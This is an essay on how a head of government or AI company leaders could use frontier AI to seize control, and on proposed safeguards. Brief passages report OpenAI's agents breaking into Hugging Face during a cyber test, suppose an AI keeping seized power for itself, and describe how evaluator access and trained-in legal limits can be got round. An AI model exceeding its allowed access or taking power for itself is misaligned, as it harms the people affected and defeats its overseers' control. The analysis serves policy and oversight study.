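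He also has an interest in ranking governments as the greater danger, since anyone who wants to keep a model in private hands benefits if people fear governments more. But his reason is sound, though incomplete. Companies have the data centres, the expertise and daily contact with the public, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Much of what they would need to do to build a dictatorship would be illegal or at least very suspicious. By June 2026 he saw the two dangers as closer to equal, writing that soon neither governments nor companies could safely have full control.

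| | Head of government | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Already commands the army and federal police | Have none, and would find it hard to build in secret |
| Voters | Can remove the leader, if the election is fair | Have no say; shareholders do, but founders may hold extra votes |
| Courts | Can rule against the leader, who may delay or disobey | Can fine, jail or break up, with the state to enforce it |
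| Secrecy | Can classify a programme and prosecute people who reveal it | Can use trade secrecy and contracts, but regulators can demand records |
| Rivals | The opposition, the legislature and state governments | Other developers, usually a few months behind |
| Power and chips | Can direct supplies in an emergency | Depend on utilities, chipmakers and permits |
| Knowledge of the model | Relies largely on what developers reveal | Know first what it can do |

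Heads of government start much closer to taking full control of a country than company leaders do, because they have armed forces that will normally obey them and can make a programme secret by law. A state takeover of an AI developer is therefore dangerous even if the company is untrustworthy, since it gives a head of government the advanced AI he lacked. The company's advantage is that it knows more about its models than outsiders do. If it keeps its best model for internal use, officials and voters may not know that there is anything to stop.

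Checking a company's power depends partly on people inside it speaking up. In its summary of Amodei's essay, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) warns that AI companies have so much money and power that leaders will be tempted to play down risks and hide warning signs. Employees who own shares have the same temptation. A civil servant who exposes wrongdoing may go to prison, but she doesn't own shares that lose value when her agency's reputation suffers.

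The state and the company might also cooperate, though the comparison assumes that they will restrain each other. A president could protect a favoured developer from regulators and competitors in return for a model loyal to him. Amodei sees an early form of this in tech companies' reluctance to criticise the US government and in the government's hostility to regulating AI. There are more innocent explanations for both. For example, the companies may fear the government, and officials may believe in free markets. Still, a company is probably more likely to form such an alliance than to fight the state, because an alliance would break fewer laws and be much less risky.

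### Why it might not happen

Both paths could stall because institutions adopt technology slowly. Armies keep equipment for decades, and most government offices have old computers and procedures. Amodei argues, in a discussion of jobs, that slow adoption will "merely buy us time", and that businesses have taken up AI faster than any earlier technology. But a leader planning a coup wouldn't have to automate the whole state, only enough surveillance and armed force to defeat the people who resisted. The surveillance is mostly software, and the Pentagon replaced one AI supplier with others in about seven months. Automating the armed force would require factories and take years, so slow adoption is a much better defence against the later steps than the early ones.

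Competition between developers also makes it harder to concentrate power, but it mainly restrains companies. While several of them have similarly capable models, no company's leaders have exclusive access for long. Competition does much less to restrain a government, which can buy from all of them on the same terms. Rivalry between countries doesn't protect people from their own rulers either. Amodei describes a world like the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers have strong AI and none can defeat the others, yet each can crush dissent at home. Open-weight models help citizens a little more, since they could use them to find security holes or organise, but a model running on a few rented chips can do far less than a state can with its data centres.

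Unreliable models might deter someone from attempting a coup with AI. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and if he was right, a coup that relied on it could fail. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the Forethought report, argued that anyone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with few humans able to keep it in check, so a system with its own aims could keep the power for itself. A careful leader would take that risk seriously, but people who attempt coups are not always careful, and a failed attempt could still kill many people.

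Errors in AI surveillance protect people less than one would hope. A model that wrongly marked one American in a thousand as disloyal would mislabel 340,000 people. That would make it nearly useless to an agency that had to justify each case in court, but a government that only wanted to frighten people could tolerate the mistakes, which might even make everyone more cautious.

The best reason for optimism is that rich democracies have been very durable. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy with a higher income per person than Argentina's in 1975 had collapsed in the four decades they studied. The United States is several times richer than that. Elected leaders have since weakened democracy in some fairly prosperous countries, including Hungary and Turkey, though mostly gradually and without a coup. The record also comes entirely from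 a time when every government needed large numbers of people to carry out its orders. If that need has helped rich democracies last, their history is a less reliable guide to a future in which governments need far fewer people.

American courts still restrained officials in 2026, though the order against Fable 5 did its damage before any judge could rule on it. Courts and elections can correct a government that makes a mistake and remains subject to the law, but they would have much more trouble stopping a leader who needed only a few days to seize power.

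## What could stop any one party from holding all the control?

Courts and elections work slowly, so most proposed safeguards try to act before a leader has both the models and an automated force. Some would forbid particular uses of the models or let outsiders see how they are used. Others would divide control of a model so that nobody could use it alone. It matters whom each proposal restrains, because a rule that restrains a company may not restrain a president, and a few such rules would give him more power.

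### Laws on what the government may do

Eighteen days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would ban the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorization (Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin, 2026). Two of these bans resemble the limits Anthropic had wanted in its contract. As law, they would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used.

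Senator Kirsten Gillibrand followed in June with the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which had no cosponsors when she announced it (Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026)). Another bill would extend its limits to the Pentagon's help for other agencies and protect staff who report misuse, according to MeriTalk. Without the limits on that help, the military could run the model for the police. But these bills cover only the military, so the FBI could still buy its own model.

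The provisions that have advanced furthest through Congress are in the annual defence policy bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved them in June with Republican support. They would require that operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and that the weapon record how it chose its targets. They would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills. The Pentagon has itself requested a two-thirds budget cut for the office that would test the weapons.

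Congress hasn't passed any of this. The House approved a more limited version in July, but a Senate vote to begin debate on its own version failed 50–46 (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The bill's future was still uncertain in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

Amodei wants to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including for police. For those used abroad, he suggests that judges or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch". Human soldiers can refuse orders, and the switch would partly replace that check. But a judge would have to learn within minutes that the weapons were being used illegally, and the executive's own engineers would probably maintain the switch. An enemy who gained access to it could also shut the weapons down and win the battle.

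A statute can also fail because officials interpret it loosely. The Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons for years without clearly defining the phrase. Surveillance is usually secret, so the people it affects can't take the government to court.

### Published rules for stopping a model

The Fable 5 shutdown showed that officials could stop a model without a published standard. The Center for American Progress would still let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure, allow court challenges and perhaps let Congress override the restriction.

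The FRONTIER Act is a House bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), no federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way.

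A company that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the fine alone might not deter it, but a wilful violation would also be a crime.

Under this act, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have had to defend his claim about the jailbreak at a hearing. But he might have avoided the hearing because his letter legally concerned foreign users, and a future secretary could also cite a ground other than catastrophic risk. The hearing would also come after the order took effect, too late to prevent a shutdown like Anthropic's.

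Some critics fear that officials would abuse any formal power to approve models. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, predicts that officials would use it to punish companies they dislike. But another Cato Institute article calls the present informal system "somehow worse than a formal licensing process", because a company can hardly dispute a decision that nobody wrote down. This seems right because, although a hostile official can abuse either system, a judge can check his decision against a written rule. Amodei's proposal would limit abuse by letting the government block a model for only four kinds of risk.

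Deciding who should do the testing is harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must start, because there is no independent market for checking models yet. The agency that blocks a model would then also judge the evidence against that model. Helen Toner told Axios that neither industry nor government should have full control. She wants a technically capable agency, outside audits, and legal liability for the companies.

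Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. A company could own AI models or the infrastructure they run on, but not both (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). This separation would make it harder for one company to control everything. But a hostile majority in Congress could close a developer down by refusing to renew its charter, and that threat could pressure developers to do the government favours.

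None of these proposals is law. Politico reported in November that Trahan was reworking her bill and might go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On November 19, three other House members published an outline for a bipartisan bill with a similar emergency power (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The administration's framework for testing models before release was still secret in October.

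Such rules restrain companies, as well as officials who want to block a model, but they don't limit what an agency does with a model it already has.

### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as Anthropic's employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators used to see a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the testing group Apollo Research, argues that this is too late. In July 2026, during a cyber test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The problem arose well before outsiders would normally have tested the model.

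Evaluators inside a company could learn about models the company never intends to sell, and could check models for hidden loyalties during training. This would reduce company leaders' main advantage, which is knowing early what their models can do.

Anthropic has begun giving a METR team this access and says METR will publish its risk assessments (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

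These checks all depend on the companies' goodwill, since no law requires them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies also run a joint business group (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a company should do this work.

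Employees also have to feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, two of whom believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information (CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

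Even with good access, evaluators may change little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. Evaluators also see only what happens at the developer. If the NSA runs a model on its own classified machines, a METR researcher in San Francisco won't know what the model is doing there.

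### Models that refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers train AI agents to obey the law even when the person giving the orders wants them to break it. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that do whatever that person asks and follow the law only if that person wants them to. They argue that the law could place duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights. They would start by allowing the government to deploy only agents that follow the law.

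There is a good case for starting by training AI to refuse criminal orders. Human officials hesitate to commit crimes partly because they might go to prison. A president can offer them a pardon, but he still has to find people who trust the offer. The threat of punishment doesn't deter software, so AI provides no such check unless someone trains it to refuse.

The main difficulty is deciding what the law is. Government lawyers often write secret opinions that declare a disputed programme legal. If the model follows those opinions, it restrains nobody. If it follows its own reading of the law, the developer that trained it is deciding legal questions for the executive, which is what the Pentagon objected to in Anthropic's contract. Perhaps the model should act on settled law and wait for a court to rule when the question is open, which seems to be what Amodei intends when he suggests training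 weapons to "seek out and respond to legitimate oversight authority", but someone would have to build a channel between a classified system and a judge.

A model trained to obey the law can apply it only to the facts it is given, so an operator could get around this limit by falsely claiming that a warrant exists. Splitting up the task or retraining the weights might also defeat it, as with any other limit trained into a model.

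No country requires AI models to follow the law. The closest measure in use is probably the "constitution" that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, in which the company instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But the document covers only general-use Claude models, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

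### The same tools for Congress, courts and the opposition

A president with excellent models could overwhelm people who have worse ones. Amodei proposes that anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, should have AI at least as capable as any the government may use against them. He compares this to the right to a lawyer. The Forethought report on AI-enabled coups recommends more broadly that several independent bodies should have access to the most capable systems, so that the executive is not the only one with access.

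Suppose a committee of Congress obtains a million pages of records about a surveillance programme, of 500 words each. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need about 17 working years to read them. A model could read them all for about $65, at the price assumed earlier for reading Americans' conversations.

The committee has to obtain the records first, though, and the executive can classify them or refuse to hand them over. The president's party may also control the committee, so the opposition would need its own access. Amodei's right has a similar limitation, because people can use it only if they know the government is acting against them.

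Equal access is harder to justify for hacking, because a model that lets the opposition find holes in a ministry's network would also let them exploit those holes, and each extra copy makes the model easier to steal. Congress and the courts could manage without most hacking capabilities. They need models that can read, analyse and check software, and enough computing time to use them seriously, which no law yet gives them.

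### Splitting the keys

Developers could encrypt a model's weights and divide the key among several holders, so that nobody could run the model alone. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to do this. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single holder learns nothing about the key, but any two holders can draw the line and find it. By using curves instead of lines, developers can require three holders out of five, or any other number.

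In a hypothetical case, five parties share control of a model: the executive, the developer, a committee of Congress, a court and an outside body. The executive wants to use the model and needs the others' consent. In this example, each of the other four has a 20% chance of giving in to an abusive request and a 90% chance of approving a proper one.

| Holders needed, including the executive | Abusive request succeeds | Proper request succeeds |
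|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 18% | 99.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.7% | 94.8% |

The weak point in the invented figures is the assumption that the holders act independently. A president whose party controls Congress and who has frightened the developer may already control both of their shares as well as the president's own.

The arrangement has technical weaknesses too. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run them, and whoever owns the machines might copy the weights then. Some chips can keep data encrypted until it is inside a protected area, but a government that physically has the chips and plenty of time is one of the hardest attackers to defend against. The holders also wouldn't necessarily know what they were agreeing to run the model for. Unless the hardware recorded each use, a model they approved for translation might be used for surveillance.

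Splitting the keys to a model among several parties would restrain both the state and the company, but only if neither could use another model instead. The idea appears mainly in research on AI governance and is not in any bill. Anthropic has said since 2025 that two people must authorise access to its weights, which guards against a rogue employee. This rule can't restrain Anthropic's leaders, because both people work for them.

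The American nuclear arsenal has the same limitation. Two officers must act together to launch a missile, but the president alone can give the order.

### Public and international developers

A public AI developer would limit companies' power by giving people an alternative. Schneier and Sanders point out that Congress already oversees about $200 billion of research and development, and that countries including Germany and Australia have public computing centres where researchers can run models. A public lab that answered to Congress could also provide AI to the legislature and the courts, so they wouldn't depend on a company or a ministry. But if the president can appoint and dismiss the lab's director, the lab can't refuse the president's demands.

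International projects try to keep any one party from holding all the control by having several governments share it. Gary Marcus has called since 2017 for an AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and the founding treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. Those rules suit physics, where nobody can do much harm with the findings, but a frontier model is useful to an army as soon as it is finished, and publishing the weights would give it to everyone.

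William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, prefer a different precedent: Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Votes depended on how much each country invested, so the United States began with 61%. Later agreements capped any member's share at 40%. A leading country might accept such a deal because it keeps most of the control at first, and its partners might accept because they get a share of the benefits and a growing say.

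The partners would still have to trust the leader to keep its word. If the data centres were in Texas, American troops could occupy them, whatever the voting rules. A consortium could also become a monopoly itself, and countries outside it would probably build a rival, as the Soviet Union did in satellite communications when it set up Intersputnik in 1971.

Amodei proposes a looser coalition of democracies that would share chips, deny them to adversaries and require members to reject AI-powered repression. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the others could expel a member that used its models to repress its own citizens but could do little else. No international body yet owns or controls a frontier model.

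### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a way to prevent a strategic monopoly without any shared institution. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if one state came close to AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and secretly spoiling training runs, then attack a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself. If every state knows this, none has much reason to seek dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that the great powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that states explain in advance how they would escalate and build data centres away from cities.

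Critics doubt that a state could tell when to attack. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival may miss the decisive advance or react to a false alarm. A better training method can't be seen from space the way a missile launch can. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence and thought such threats could make conflict more likely. Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that an attack might only delay a project. That is especially true after training ends, because the owner can keep copies of the weights anywhere.

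Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence doesn't need perfect information. This is fair, because a state may hold back even if it thinks an attack is only fairly likely. But the critics' point about timing is serious. If the leader's advantage lasts three months, its rivals have to notice it, agree on what it means and decide to risk a war within that time.

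Deterrence restrains only what states do to each other. If the president used an American data centre to watch Americans, China would have no obvious reason to bomb it.

### One order for domestic surveillance

Suppose a president secretly orders a developer to supply a model without limits, so that an agency can search purchased data about Americans and rank them by how likely they are to oppose him.

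| Proposal | Effect on the order | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on surveillance of Americans by the Pentagon | Stops it there, but not at a civilian agency | Bills only |
| Ban on buying Americans' data without a warrant | Stops the searches at every agency it covers | Passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate |
| Published release rules | Little, since this isn't a public release | Bills and outlines |
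| Embedded evaluators | May expose it | Voluntary, under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Law-following model | Refuses what is illegal, until someone retrains it | No legal requirement |
| Equal access for other branches | Helps expose it later | Not adopted |
| Split keys | Delays it while the agency finds another model | Not adopted between institutions |
| Public developer | None, and may make the order easier to carry out | Exists in a few other countries |
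| International project | Delays it, if the partners object | None for frontier models |
| Deterrence between states | None | Disputed whether it exists |

A ban on buying the data would be the most effective safeguard, because it would make the searches themselves illegal. Much of this searching would be legal today, so a model that follows the law would probably help with it. If Congress passed the ban, the same model would refuse, and the president would need engineers to retrain it, but any of them might tell others about it.

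A developer that receives a government order can challenge it in court, while citizens who only suspect that the government is watching them have trouble getting a court to hear their case. But if the developer is willing to comply, there may be no lawsuit. Yahoo did fight an order in 2007, when it refused a secret demand for customers' data. It lost the following year, after the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and the public didn't learn that Yahoo was the company until 2013.

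Evaluators might notice if the developer retrained the model in its ordinary offices. They would be much less likely to notice if staff with security clearances did the work in a secure building, and they would have no chance if the limit was only a clause in a contract, because deleting the clause wouldn't change the model. Whistleblower protection would help, but California's law for employees of frontier developers mainly covers catastrophic risks, and a surveillance programme isn't obviously one.

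Split keys and foreign partners could keep the president from using one particular model. But open-weight models are only a few months behind, and the president could use one of those for work that doesn't require the best model, such as reading location records.

The president who might give such an order can also veto the law that would forbid it. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so even if they all voted to override a veto, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have no consensus yet on what an AI law should contain. The annual defence bill may be the most likely way to pass such a law, since Congress overrode Trump's veto of one on January 1, 2021. But the Senate committee's version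 of this year's bill is weakest on domestic surveillance.
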